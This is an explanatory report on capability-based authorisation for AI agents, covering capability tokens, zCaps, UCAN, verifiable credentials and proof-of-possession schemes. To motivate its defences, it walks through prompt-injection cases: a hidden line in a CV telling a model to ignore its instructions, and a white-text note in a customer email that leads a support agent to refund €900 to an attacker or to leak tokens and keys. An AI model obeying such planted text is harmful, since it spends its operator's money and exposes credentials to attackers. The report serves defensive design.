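# Capability-based authorisation for AI agents: capability tokens, verifiable credentials and checking requests against grants

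## What is a capability, and what problem of AI agents is it meant to solve?

In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable grant that names a resource and what the holder may do to it. A program with a capability to write to one file can write to that file and, if it holds no other capabilities, to no other file. *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Levy's 1984 history of capability machines, credits the term to Dennis and Van Horn of MIT, who introduced it in 1966 in a design for a supervisor, the program that keeps many users' computations apart on a shared computer. The chapter adds that a few earlier machines already addressed memory in a similar way. Dennis and Van Horn's design gave each computation a list of capabilities, each of which pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and stated whether the computation could read, write or execute it. In 1975 Saltzer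 and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, described a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves the presenter's right to access the object it names.

For decades, capability-based authorisation was studied mostly by designers of operating systems. Researchers now study it for AI agents, which are programs that use a large language model to choose and carry out actions such as sending an email, editing a file or refunding a customer.

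### How an agent acts

An agent works in a loop. Software assembles a text from the developer's instructions, the user's message, a description of the available tools and whatever the agent has fetched so far. The model continues this text. If the continuation contains a tool call (a tool's name and a value for each of its arguments), the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and passes it all back to the model. The loop ends when the model produces an answer without a tool call.

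The model only produces text. The software around it holds the payment key or the mailbox password and uses it to run whatever call the model has written. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) traces this step through three public code bases: LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the agent toolkit of the payments company Stripe. In LangChain, a parser extracts a tool name and an input from the model's output, a dispatcher looks the name up in a table, and the tool runs on that input. A schema can reject a malformed argument, such as a word where a number belongs, but it doesn't check whether a well-formed account number belongs to the merchant or to a thief.

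All three code bases let a developer limit which tools an agent can see, which is called tool gating. Mellafe Zuvic calls it "capability gating", though it has little to do with capabilities in the older sense. By default, none of the code bases checks the values in each call against a policy before the tool runs. In a demonstration with a mock merchant, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain's ordinary dispatcher a fixed call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and the dispatcher carried it out. The audit covers default behaviour in particular versions of public code. Developers can add their own check, and Stripe's remote service may have one that isn't visible in the public code.

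Suresh and Gao (2026) argue in *AgentCap* that agents both choose an action and decide whether to allow it, two decisions that security systems ordinarily keep separate. This matters more because the choice is not always the user's own.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection steers an agent towards someone else's aims through text planted in material the agent reads. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve them for interview.

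The title refers to an older attack, in which a visitor to a website types database commands into a form. Developers can stop that attack by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, so that the database never executes the data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection, and wants designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do. Among the 27 models that Mellafe Zuvic compared, the success rate of attacks using planted text ranged from 0% to 100%, but a model that resists every attack in one set may still fail against others.

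Suppose that one company runs shops A and B through a single payment account. Shop A's support agent reads customers' email and issues refunds using the key to that account. An attacker who has placed order 5521 with shop B emails the agent a complaint about a late parcel. Below the complaint, the attacker adds a note in white text on a white background, claiming that shop B has charged order 5521 twice and that support must refund €900 at once. If the model treats the note as an instruction, it writes a well-formed refund call, the software runs it, and the payment service accepts it because the key is valid. The attacker doesn't have to break through any check because, as Suresh and Gao point out, an injection need only redirect an agent that already has the authority.

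### Who may do what: the access matrix

We can see what the payment service could have done differently by looking at how systems store permissions. The standard picture is the access matrix from Lampson's *Protection* (1971), a table in which each cell lists what one party may do to one resource. Writers differ on whether the parties are the rows or the columns. This report uses rows for agents and columns for resources, as in the table below.

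| | refunds.csv | customers.csv |
|---|---|---|
| **Support agent** | read, write | read |
| **Reporting agent** | read | no access |

An access list stores this matrix by column. The system keeps a list for refunds.csv, with the entries "read, write" for the support agent and "read" for the reporting agent, and checks it whenever an agent asks for the file. A capability list stores the matrix by row. The support agent holds one capability to read and write refunds.csv and another to read customers.csv, and it presents the one it needs. Saltzer and Schroeder compare the first arrangement to a shop clerk who checks a list of credit customers, and the second to a lock that opens for anyone with the key. Because the lock opens however the holder got the key, it is harder to establish who is accountable. They add that most real systems combine the two, with one guard checking a list and handing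 out temporary tickets that other guards later accept.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* that the choice between access lists and capabilities matters, even though both record the same facts. An access list points from the file to the agent, so the agent needs a separate way to refer to the file, usually a name that anybody can write down. A capability points from the agent to the file, so it can both identify the file and authorise its use.

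The problem with bare names is ambient authority, which Miller and colleagues define as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. In their example, Unix file permissions, a program names a file, and the request succeeds or fails according to who is running the program. The support agent's payment key is ambient in the same way. The model names an order and an amount, and the software attaches the key to every call, whatever the call is for. Rules based on identity or role narrow the choice of tools, but Suresh and Gao note that they commonly do so for a whole session at a time.

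### The confused deputy

The classic example of a problem caused by ambient authority involves a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Hardy published the story in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988 and called it nearly true, with inessential details changed. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could run it and name a file to receive debugging output. The staff then extended the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To do this, the compiler needed a new permission, the "home files license", which let it write to files in its home directory. That directory also held the billing records, in a file called BILL. One user learned the name and gave it to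 the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler passed the name to the operating system to open, the operating system checked the compiler's license, which covered everything in SYSX, and opened BILL, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds none that works. Refusing to write to other directories would have blocked users who had good reason to send output there. The programmers could not have written in a ban on SYSX, because the name did not exist at the time, and some users might have had legitimate access to that directory anyway. A ban on BILL alone would have left other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct until the staff granted the compiler its licence. From then on, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own licence and the permissions of the user who started it, and it had no way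 to specify which to use for a given file.

That is a confused deputy, a program that someone else induces to misuse its legitimate power. Tymshare first added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file grew until Hardy needed fourteen logical operators to write them down.

The support agent with the poisoned email fits the same pattern almost part for part.

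| | Tymshare's compiler | The support agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Deputy** | the compiler | the model and the software that runs its tool calls |
| **Legitimate power** | a licence to write anywhere in SYSX | a key that refunds any order in either shop |
| **Purpose of that power** | recording usage statistics | refunding shop A's customers |
| **Outsider** | a user of the compiler | the sender of the email |
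| **What the outsider supplies** | the name BILL | an order number in shop B and an amount |
| **What the system checks** | the compiler's licence | the payment key |
| **Damage** | lost billing records | €900 for the attacker |

The agent is worse off in one respect, because Tymshare invited its users to name a file, whereas the shop never asked strangers to direct its refunds. The shop wanted the email as information, but the model treated part of it as a command.

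### What joining name and permission achieves

Hardy's remedy was to replace bare file names with capabilities. The compiler would use its own capability to write statistics to STAT, and a capability supplied by the user to write debugging output. A user without permission to write to BILL would have no capability for it to give the compiler, and typing the name "BILL" would not open the file. Because a capability combines a reference to a file with permission to use it, a user could no longer name a file and rely on the compiler's permission to write to it.

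The same holds for the agent. An email is only text and gives the agent no authority. If the payment service requires a capability for each refund, and the agent's capability covers only orders from shop A, a request to refund order 5521 from shop B fails regardless of why the model made it.

This removes only one kind of confusion. Miller and colleagues warn that a program which tries every key on its ring until one fits can still end up a confused deputy, because it no longer keeps track of what each key was for. Agent software that takes a call from the model and looks for a capability to match it has much the same problem. A planted note that asks for an undeserved €45 on an order of shop A would get through. David C regards the classical problem as fixable because Hardy's programmers could have written the compiler to use the right capability at each step. A model has no comparable place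 to make that fix, and David C calls it "inherently confusable". Suresh and Gao also concede that a narrow capability is not enough when an attacker alters the arguments of an otherwise legitimate operation, and they add a separate check on where sensitive values came from.

### The refund example

The remaining harm depends on how much the agent's capabilities allow. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires, chiefly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. The shop's owner can state the support agent's job exactly: refund orders of shop A, at most €50 per refund and €200 in total, until 18:00.

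An effect is a change or disclosure that an action causes, such as a refund. The grant is the set of effects that the owner has authorised the agent to cause, together with their limits. A request is a concrete action that the model proposes, with all its argument values. A request at 15:00 to refund €45 on an order of shop A lies within the grant. A request for €60 on that order does not, and neither does one for €45 on an order of shop B or one for €45 at 18:05. If the agent has already refunded €170 that day, even the first request is too large. The subset check tests whether everything in a request lies within the grant.

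According to David C, a prompt injection can at worst do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the agent holds the company's payment key, the attacker could refund every refundable order in two shops, whereas under the grant they could refund at most €200, on orders of shop A, before 18:00. The owner can work out this limit without knowing anything about the model, provided that no refund can bypass the check, a condition Saltzer and Schroeder call complete mediation.

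### Signatures and keys

On a single computer, the operating system can make capabilities unforgeable by keeping them where programs cannot alter them. An agent often calls services on other companies' machines, which share no operating system with it, so a digital signature is used to prevent forgery instead. The signer has a key pair, which consists of a private key that the signer keeps secret and a mathematically linked public key that anyone may have. An algorithm computes a signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can test whether the signature fits the message. Nobody can feasibly produce a signature that fits without the private key, and the test fails if someone changes the message afterwards, say from €50 to €500.

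A capability token is a capability written as a signed message. An issuer signs it, a holder presents it and a verifier checks it. In the refund example, the issuer is a service that acts for the shop's owner, the holder is the agent, and the verifier sits in front of the payment service. Suresh and Gao use tokens of this kind, and their verifier can confirm the signed terms without contacting the issuer.

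A signed message can still be copied. Miller and colleagues noted that holders of certificates in SPKI, an earlier system of signed certificates, could give copies to any other party. They classed such certificates as keys and reserved the full sense of "capability" for systems in which a program can pass a capability only to a party it already has a capability to reach.

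## How does a capability token authorise a single action?

A signature alone does not make a capability token safe, because anyone can copy a signed message. The token must also specify who may use it, where and for what, and whoever presents it must prove with each request that they are the named party. How much of this a system needs depends on whether the capability ever leaves the machine that enforces it.

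### Capabilities that stay on the host and capabilities that travel

*Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), a draft survey for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, sorts capability systems partly by where they keep the terms of a grant. In some systems the host (the machine or platform that runs the program) stores the terms, and the program holds only a reference to them. In others the terms travel with the permission as a signed certificate.

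In the first arrangement, the support agent's host could keep a table in which entry 7 reads "refund orders of shop A, at most €50 each". The model writes "use entry 7" in its call, and the host looks up the terms. The number 7 means nothing on another machine or to another agent with its own table, so it is harmless if the model repeats it to a stranger. Dennis and Van Horn's capability lists worked much the same way.

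This only works while the host controls access to everything the capability covers. A payment service on another company's machine cannot read the host's table. One solution is an opaque token, a long random string that the payment service sends back to the issuer to learn the terms. With a certificate, the service can check the signed terms itself without contacting the issuer. But the issuer can't cancel a certificate by deleting a row in a table, so withdrawing one early requires another mechanism.

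### What the token contains

The shop's agent deals with an outside payment service, so its token is a certificate. The fields below are typical, though their names and divisions vary by format.

| Field | In the refund token | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| **Issuer** | the authorisation service that acts for shop A's owner | a stranger, or the agent, writing a grant of its own |
| **Holder** | the public key of the component that signs the agent's requests | someone else using a copy |
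| **Audience** | the verifier in front of the payment service | use at another service that trusts the same issuer |
| **Resource** | orders of shop A | refunds on shop B's orders |
| **Action** | refund | a change to the shop's payout account |
| **Limits** | €50 per refund, €200 in total | larger refunds |
| **Expiry** | 18:00 today | use tonight or next month |
| **Identifier** | a random number unique to this token | mix-ups when the verifier adds up refunds or looks for a withdrawn token |
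| **Signature** | the issuer's, over all the fields above | any alteration, such as €50 to €500 |

The audience field identifies the service a token is meant for. Suppose the owner also runs a gift-card service that accepts tokens from the same issuer and gives refunds. Without an audience field, a token meant for the payment service might work there too. To enforce the €200 limit, the verifier has to keep its own running total, because a signed token cannot record what the agent has refunded since the issuer signed it.

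A grant can be much narrower than the shop's. Deville, in *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale*, describes a software agent that books a rental car and may have to cancel it if the flight falls through. A grant written in advance couldn't name the booking, and permission to cancel any booking would be too broad. In Deville's example, the rental service therefore issues a credential when the car is booked. The credential lets only the agent that made booking CAR-123 cancel it, and only until pickup.

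### From proposal to refund

At 09:00 the owner approves the grant, and the authorisation service signs the token. The service gives the token to a signing component, a small program that runs outside the model and holds a private key. The token's holder field contains the matching public key.

At 15:00 the model writes a refund call for €45 on order 3108 of shop A. The agent software passes the call to the signing component instead of running it. The component puts the order, the amount, the recipient's name and the time into a request, together with a nonce, which is a random value it uses only once. It signs the request, attaches the token and sends both to the verifier, which then works through these checks:

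1. Does the issuer's signature fit the token, and does the verifier recognise that issuer as acting for the owner of shop A?
2. Does the audience field name this verifier, and is it still before 18:00?
3. Does the signature on the request fit the public key in the token's holder field?
4. Is the nonce new?
5. Does the refund lie within the grant? (This is the subset check.)

If any answer is no, the verifier refuses the request. If every answer is yes, it calls the payment service with the real payment key, which the agent never holds, and returns the result.

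The third check links the two signatures by comparing keys. Without it, a thief could attach a stolen token to a request signed with the thief's own key, and each signature would pass by itself. Zagidulin and Caballero credit this comparison, more than the credential, with stopping one party from exercising another's delegation. They also warn that proving control of a key does not show that the issuer meant to allow this particular request. To show that, the signature has to cover the request itself.

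The token permits an action, and the request asks for it to be carried out. UCAN, a family of specifications for signed capabilities, illustrates the difference with a borrowed car. Akiko gives Boris her keys in a café, which allows him to drive her car, but she might find it rude if he drove off at once. Asking him to run an errand is a separate act. In the same way, the shop's token permits refunds, but only the signed request orders one now, for €45 on order 3108.

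Some designs issue a new token for every tool call. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *AI Agent Authorization* describes a toolkit, still a preview, in which an interceptor stops each call and uses a policy engine to check whether the agent may make it. If the policy allows the call, the interceptor obtains a token for that tool, action and resource, with a recommended lifetime of one to ten minutes. A guard at the tool checks the token's signature, audience and expiry, and whether it has already been used. The guard then applies a second policy and writes a receipt for audits.

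A token that expires after five minutes gives a thief less time to use it than one that lasts until 18:00. But the policy engine now decides which calls to allow. If the interceptor issued a token for every call the model wrote, it would also issue one for the attacker's €900 refund. The toolkit's example rules match the names of agents, tools and actions, and set limits such as the number of results. Capping the refund amount would need a separate rule.

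### How zCaps and UCAN sign a request

Two certificate formats illustrate these steps. Both identify each party by a decentralised identifier (DID), which a verifier uses to obtain that party's public key. The simplest kind of DID contains the key itself.

A zCap, short for authorisation capability, is a signed document defined in the W3C Credentials Community Group's *Authorization Capabilities for Linked Data*. Its `invocationTarget` field contains the resource's web address, and its `allowedAction` field lists what the holder may do there. Authority starts from a root zCap, which the verifier builds from its own record of who controls the address. That controller can sign a narrower zCap for someone else. Every zCap delegated in this way must have an expiry time, and verifiers should reject one that expires more than three months from now.

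To use a zCap over the web, software on the agent's side signs the HTTP request, the message that a browser or program sends to a server. According to the Interop Alliance's *zCap (Authorization Capabilities) Developer’s Guide*, the software compresses the whole zCap and puts it in one header with the action. Another header holds a digest of the request's body, a short fingerprint that changes if the body changes. The signature covers both headers, the address and the time. If an attacker changes €45 to €450 in the body, the fingerprint no longer matches and the request fails. Programs that don't use web requests can instead add a signed proof to a document, with the proof naming the target, the capability and the action.

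In UCAN (User-Controlled Authorization Network), a grant specifies the action as a command, written as a path. A grant for `/refund` also covers `/refund/create`. A subject field identifies the party whose authority the holder is using, and by default that party is also the resource. The grant can also set conditions on the values in a request, such as `["<=", ".amount", 50]`, which limits the amount to 50. If the request omits the amount or gives it as text, the condition is false.

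To act, the holder signs an invocation. UCAN requires it to contain the command, its arguments, a nonce, an expiry field and references to the grants that prove the holder's authority. The receiving service must reject the invocation unless the arguments satisfy the conditions in every one of those grants. The specification recommends that an invocation expire within a few minutes, which allows for differences between clocks but leaves little time to reuse an intercepted message.

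| | zCap | UCAN |
|---|---|---|
| **Resource** | the web address of shop A's refunds | the subject, with conditions that can name shop A |
| **Action** | an entry such as "write" | a command such as `/refund/create` |
| **Holder** | `controller` | `aud` |
| **€50 limit** | a rule the service defines for its own addresses | a condition on the amount |
| **What the holder signs** | the web request, or a document with a proof attached | an invocation with the command and its arguments |

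The row for the €50 limit matters most to the shop. An action such as "write" is coarse, so a zCap relies on the address to say what the holder may write to. The amount sits in the request's body, and Zagidulin and Caballero note that the signature protects the body but the zCap's own rules for narrowing a grant do not reach into it. The format once relied on caveats for such limits. Its current draft replaces them with additions to the address, so the shop could define an address ending in `?max=50` and program its service to enforce the number. With UCAN the owner can write the limit directly into the grant. Neither format has an audience field separate from the resource, since both expect the target to do the verifying. (UCAN's `aud` field names the holder in a grant but the receiving service in an invocation, which is a good way to confuse the two.)

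The zCap and UCAN specifications are both unfinished. The zCap draft has a to-do note where the validation procedure should be, and the Interop Alliance says deployed practice is significantly ahead of the specification. A developer building a verifier from that draft would have to take the missing security checks from existing code. The UCAN texts are release candidates.

### What a thief can do with a copy

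A bearer token works for anyone who has a copy. Deville compares this to sharing an online document with anyone who has the link, which is convenient but gives the owner no control over who else gets the link.

Suppose a developer turns on detailed logging at 14:00 to trace a fault, and the log records the refund token. A contractor who can read the log copies the token. If it is a bearer token, the contractor can place four orders with shop A and refund €50 on each before 18:00. The issuer's signature is genuine and every refund is within the limits, so the verifier accepts them. A token in the model's prompt can also leak, because an attacker can plant an email that tells the model to include the token in a reply.

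With proof of possession, the token names a public key, and the verifier requires a signature made with the matching private key. The contractor cannot produce that signature, so the copied token alone does not authorise a request. It still reveals some information, such as who issued the grant and how much the agent may refund. If the log recorded a complete signed request, the contractor could resend it with the same order and amount, but a verifier that records used nonces would reject it. Zagidulin and Caballero accordingly rank theft as the main danger of bearer tokens and replay as the second, and they advise against using bearer tokens anywhere in a system for agents.

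Three common methods prove possession, and they differ in what the signature covers:

- **DPoP** (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) has the client sign a short proof for each request, which covers the HTTP method and the address. If the amount is in the request's body, the proof doesn't cover it.
- **Mutual TLS** works on the encrypted connection between two machines. Both sides present certificates when they connect, and the issuer ties the token to the client's certificate. The method establishes who opened the connection but leaves no signature on an individual refund.
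- **HTTP message signatures** cover whichever parts of the request the parties choose. With a digest of the body among them, the signature fixes the amount too. Deployed zCaps use an early draft of this standard and are moving to the final version.

A proof that covers only the HTTP method and address is a particular problem for agents, because many reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them. Over the web, every MCP tool call uses the same address and HTTP method, so such a proof doesn't show whether the call is a refund or an order lookup. Zagidulin and Caballero describe a specification called KYA-OS that uses a signed digest of the call itself, including the tool's arguments, valid for at most sixty seconds.

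Bearer tokens are still the norm, however. OAuth is the standard most websites use to give applications access to accounts. According to Zagidulin and Caballero, its current security guidance recommends tying tokens to a key but doesn't require it, and most deployments don't do it. OpenWallet Foundation Labs also make tying tokens to a key optional in their toolkit and recommend it for high-value tools.

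### Where the private key should be

Proof of possession protects a token only as long as the key stays secret, which is hard to ensure when an agent holds the key. The key can leak even if it is never in the prompt. Developers often supply keys through environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. An agent that can run shell commands may be able to read those settings too, and an attacker can plant a note telling it to print them. Anyone who gets both the key and the token can then make valid requests from anywhere until the token expires.

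Zagidulin and Caballero conclude that a more deterministic component outside the agent should hold the key and sign on the agent's behalf. But KYA-OS by default keeps the key in the agent's own process, and zCaps and UCAN leave the choice to whoever deploys them. The Interop Alliance prefers a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key.

Moving the key stops an attacker from stealing it through the agent, but not from using it that way. The planted request for an undeserved €45 refund on a shop A order still succeeds, because the signing component signs any well-formed call and the verifier then finds the token, keys and amount valid. A signing component that obeys every call is in effect another confused deputy, and its signature shows which component sent the request but not who initiated the refund.

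The separation still helps the owner, because the attacker must keep working through the agent and loses access when somebody shuts down the agent or the signing component. The losses also stay within what the grant allows. To reduce them further, the signing component would need to check calls against evidence that the model cannot supply or forge, such as the owner's approval on a separate device or a returns record that the agent cannot edit.

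### A worked design: identity-verified tokens

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026), a September proposal from Accenture Labs, combines most of these parts. Its token names the agent, the party granting the permission, the target service and limits such as a budget and an expiry date. The service can verify the agent's identity by challenge and response. It sends a random string, the agent's security layer signs the string with the agent's private key, and the service checks the signature against the agent's known public key.

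In their example, a user plans a trip for two from Los Angeles to Paris with a budget of $5,000. The user signs a token for a coordinating agent, Atlas, which gives a narrower token to a flight agent, Skyway. Skyway may search for flights and hold seats within $1,500, but may not pay for them. Once the user approves the whole plan, Atlas revokes the holding tokens and issues short-lived booking tokens with more precise amounts. If a poisoned flight listing compromised Skyway during the search, Skyway could hold unwanted seats, but a service that enforced the token would refuse payment.

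A wallet holds the user's keys and credentials. It runs as a separate process, outside any model's context, and accepts only messages of a fixed form. Agents can tell it to contact a service but cannot extract the raw credentials. When the wallet refuses a request, it always gives the same message, because varied refusals would let an attacker work out its rules by trial and error.

Subramanian and Sengupta argue that when the keys are in such a module, nobody can extract credentials through the model's context window, "by construction". This is a fair claim about private keys if the module has no flaws, but it is weaker for what the wallet produces. The remaining risks they list include a signed presentation of credentials passing through the model's context. They suggest that the wallet send the presentation straight to the service and tell the agent only whether verification succeeded.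 They also list the risk of a hijacked agent requesting one disclosure after another, and propose rate limits and user approval for each disclosure.

The proof of identity also has gaps. The proposal makes it optional for services, and if a service skips the challenge, a leaked token works as a bearer token. If the service does issue a challenge, the agent signs a random string, not the details of the booking. Zagidulin and Caballero's stricter rule, which requires a signature over each request, would tie the proof to the flight and the price.

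Subramanian and Sengupta support the design with diagrams and the travel walk-through, which show how the messages fit together. They report no measurements of the delay the wallet adds and no tests of attacks on it, so nobody has yet shown how well it resists commands from a hijacked agent.

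## What does a verifiable credential add, and can it carry permission itself?

A capability token identifies its holder by a public key. A payment service can use that key to check that the holder signed a refund request, but not to find out which company runs the agent or who will answer for a wrong refund. A verifiable credential can supply this information. It is a statement about a subject, signed by an issuer, that a third party can verify. Some recent designs for AI agents also put the agent's permission in the credential, but people who work on these standards disagree about this choice.

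### How a verifiable credential works

Verifiable credentials usually follow the format in *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. The 2024 text was still a draft, and version 2.0 became a standard in May 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C standard*.

Suppose a business registry issues a credential confirming that the company behind shops A and B runs the support agent. The registry is the issuer, the agent is the subject, and the payment service is the verifier. The holder, which stores and presents the credential, is the agent's signing component. The subject is typically the holder (Terbu, 2025, *SD-JWT VC*), but a parent can hold a child's vaccination record.

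The credential contains claims about the subject, such as the operator's name and company number. It also contains metadata, including the issuer, its validity dates, and a status entry that points to a record of withdrawn credentials. Its proof is usually the issuer's digital signature.

The holder shows a verifier what W3C calls a "verifiable presentation". *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how one agent can check another's presentation, and the payment service could do the same. The verifier first confirms by challenge and response that the presenter controls the agent's key, then checks the issuer's signature, the expiry date and whether the presenter is the credential's subject.

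These checks do not establish that the claims are true. A careless registry can sign a false company number, and the signature will still pass. The verifier therefore needs its own list of trusted issuers and has to decide which kinds of claims to trust from each.

### Showing only part of a credential

A credential often contains more than a verifier needs. With selective disclosure, the holder can reveal some claims and hide the rest without invalidating the issuer's signature. One common format for this is SD-JWT, which extends the JSON Web Token, a widely used format for signed messages.

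The issuer combines each claim with a random value, called a salt, and computes a hash of the result. Nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the claim. The issuer signs the list of hashes and gives the holder the claims and their salts. To reveal a claim, the holder sends the claim and its salt to the verifier, which recomputes the hash and looks for it in the signed list.

The salt prevents guessing. The last four digits of a card number have only 10,000 possible values, so without a salt a verifier could hash them all and see which one matched.

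Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for purchases made by agents. In an example from AP2's *Agent Authorization*, a user pays $150 for a Holland Lop rabbit. The user's card credential reveals the last four digits, the card network and a credential number, and hides its other fields.

### Two credentials for the refund agent

The support agent could hold two credentials that look alike but serve different purposes, one to identify its operator and the other to carry its permission.

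| | Operator credential | Permission credential |
|---|---|---|
| **Type** | `AgentOperatorCredential` | `DelegationCredential` |
| **Issuer** | a business registry | the authorisation service that acts for shop A's owner |
| **Subject** | the support agent | the capability to refund orders of shop A |
| **Content** | the agent's operator is Example Retail Ltd, company number 12345 | the support agent may refund orders of shop A, at most €50 each and €200 in total |
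| **Valid until** | 31 December 2027 | 18:00 today |
| **Proof** | the registry's signature | the authorisation service's signature |
| **Likely verifiers** | any service the agent deals with | the verifier in front of the payment service |

The operator credential identifies a company that the payment service can contact when something goes wrong, but it doesn't give the service a reason to approve a particular refund. Madhira (2026) makes this point in *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* with the example of an insurance claim that several companies' agents handle together. An insurer's negotiating agent may have to prove who it is, but the other side also needs to know the range within which the agent may settle, which proof of identity doesn't supply.

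In the AgentDID framework, credentials describe an agent without granting it permission. Issuers certify where the agent comes from, what it can do and which regulations it complies with. To check which model the agent uses, an issuer sends it a fresh prompt and looks for a watermark, a detectable pattern that the model leaves in its text. The issuer also tests the agent's tools and runs benchmarks. One sample credential, of type `AgentCapabilityCredential`, uses "capability" to mean ability rather than permission and records a score of 0.785 on the AgentBench benchmark.

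Credentials like these go out of date while an agent runs, so Xu and colleagues add live checks. A verifier can give the agent a small task, such as summarising a text, fetching the date and computing a hash before a deadline. It can also compare hashes to see whether both agents have the same record of their conversation. In tests on an Ethereum test network, delays stayed within seconds and fees below one dollar. But a hijacked agent could pass all these checks because it still has its key, model and tools.

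### The dispute over permission

In July 2025 Alan Karp, an advocate of capabilities, complained on a W3C mailing list that several designs for AI agents made the mistake of using verifiable credentials for permissions. A reply by Andrieu (2025) contains the full exchange that followed.

Karp compared a licence to drive a truck with a certificate that lets its holder query and update a database. Delegating the licence makes no sense, but the certificate's holder might well let someone else run queries. Anyone might need to check the licence, so its issuer has to publicise any revocation widely, whereas only the database needs to check the certificate. Karp thought that using one specification for both would cause confusion.

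Manu Sporny, an editor of the credentials standard, agreed and quoted its statement that "Authorization is not an appropriate use for this specification". He wanted volunteers to finish the zCap specification instead. Gabe Cohen, another editor, saw no problem with combining a permission and a credential if they have the same lifecycle, though he found separate documents easier to reason about.

Adrian Gropper, who works on a system for sharing health records, asked what was wrong with attaching a credential to a request. An authorisation server needs to identify who is accountable, and a physician can show this with a credential. Karp's objection does not rule out this use, because the server treats the credential as evidence when deciding whether to grant permission, not as the permission itself.

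Andrieu himself objected on linguistic grounds that credentials are statements of fact, and a statement about a command is not a command. For example, Manu can state that Joe commands you to smile, even if Joe never did. A reader also cannot tell from such a credential whether someone has already carried out the command.

This is a good reason not to treat a credential as a request, but a weaker reason not to use one as a grant, because "the agent may refund orders of shop A" is a statement of fact about what the owner allows. With a zCap or UCAN grant, too, the holder has to sign a separate request to make a refund. Karp's objection is harder to answer, because a credential format has no built-in rules for delegation, so designers who use it must write their own.

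### Three designs that put permission in a signed envelope

According to Zagidulin and Caballero, **KYA-OS** wraps a zCap in a verifiable credential. The credential's subject is the capability, and a separate field names the agent that may use it. The format has standard fields for an expiry time and a maximum amount in a named currency. If an agent asks to do something it has no permission for, the server returns a signed message with a web address where the user can consent. Once the user consents, the authorisation service issues the credential and the agent tries again.

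The **Agent Authorization Envelope** is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force. Kroehl (2026), in *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)*, puts three blocks inside a verifiable credential: a mandate, constraints and a period of validity. The shop's grant might look like this, in shortened form:

```json
"mandate": {
  "actions": ["refund"],
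  "grants": [{
    "action_binding": "sha256:...",
    "type_fields": ["verb"],
    "disposition": "allow",
    "constraints": [
      { "type": "exact", "field": "shop", "value": "A" },
      { "type": "range", "field": "amount_cents", "lo": 1, "hi": 5000 }
    ]
  }]
},
"constraints": {
  "total_refunded": { "value": 200, "currency": "EUR", "required": true }
},
"validity": {
  "not_before": "2026-12-05T09:00:00Z",
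  "not_after": "2026-12-05T18:00:00Z"
}
```

The `action_binding` field contains a hash of the type of action, here a refund. The hash leaves out the amount and the shop, because otherwise every refund would need its own grant. A grant can allow an action, forbid it or put it on hold, and a matching "forbid" overrides any "allow". If no grant matches, the verifier must refuse.

A verifier that read only the `actions` list would find "refund" and might approve €900. Kroehl's draft therefore requires a verifier to reject the whole envelope if it cannot evaluate the grants or any constraint marked as required. The €200 total is not among the three constraint types that Kroehl recommends, so the shop would have to define it, and a payment service that didn't recognise it would have to refuse every refund. This is safe, but the shop and the payment service need to agree on their vocabulary beforehand.

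**Delegate SD-JWT**, or dSD-JWT, is a draft by Gareth Oliver of Google. In an ordinary SD-JWT, the holder can sign each presentation to prove possession of a key. *Delegate SD-JWT* (Oliver, 2026) lets that signature also cover a new payload containing an agent's public key and the limits on what the agent may do. The agent can then sign with its own key, and the verifier can trace the signatures back to the original issuer.

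The new payload also supports selective disclosure, so a shopping agent can show a merchant that it may buy there without revealing which other merchants the user approved. But the draft leaves each application to define what a permission means. It has no standard fields for the resource or the action, and it doesn't require a delegated permission to be narrower than the one it came from.

### What designers lose and gain

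Zagidulin and Caballero examine KYA-OS and dSD-JWT in the November 2026 draft of their survey. They don't regard any of the problems they find as fatal, but they think projects that start from credentials routinely underestimate the work.

One loss is the separation between keys for making claims and keys for delegating permissions. A company can publish separate keys for making claims, delegating permissions and using permissions. A zCap verifier checks that the signer used a key meant for delegation, but the credentials standard requires a key meant for making claims. If the shop's personnel department has such a key for staff credentials, a thief who steals it could also sign permissions to issue refunds.

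AgentDID's sample key list lists the agent's everyday key for making claims but no key for delegating permissions. Under the zCap rule, this agent could not delegate anything, but if permissions were ordinary credentials, it could delegate with its everyday key.

A verifier may also mistake a claim for a permission. Ordinary credential software accepts any valid credential from a trusted issuer, whether it records that an agent works for Acme or that the agent may transfer Acme's funds. The payment service may rightly trust the business registry about company numbers, but the registry has no right to authorise refunds from shop A. A capability verifier avoids this mistake by starting from the resource and checking whether the permission comes from the resource's owner.

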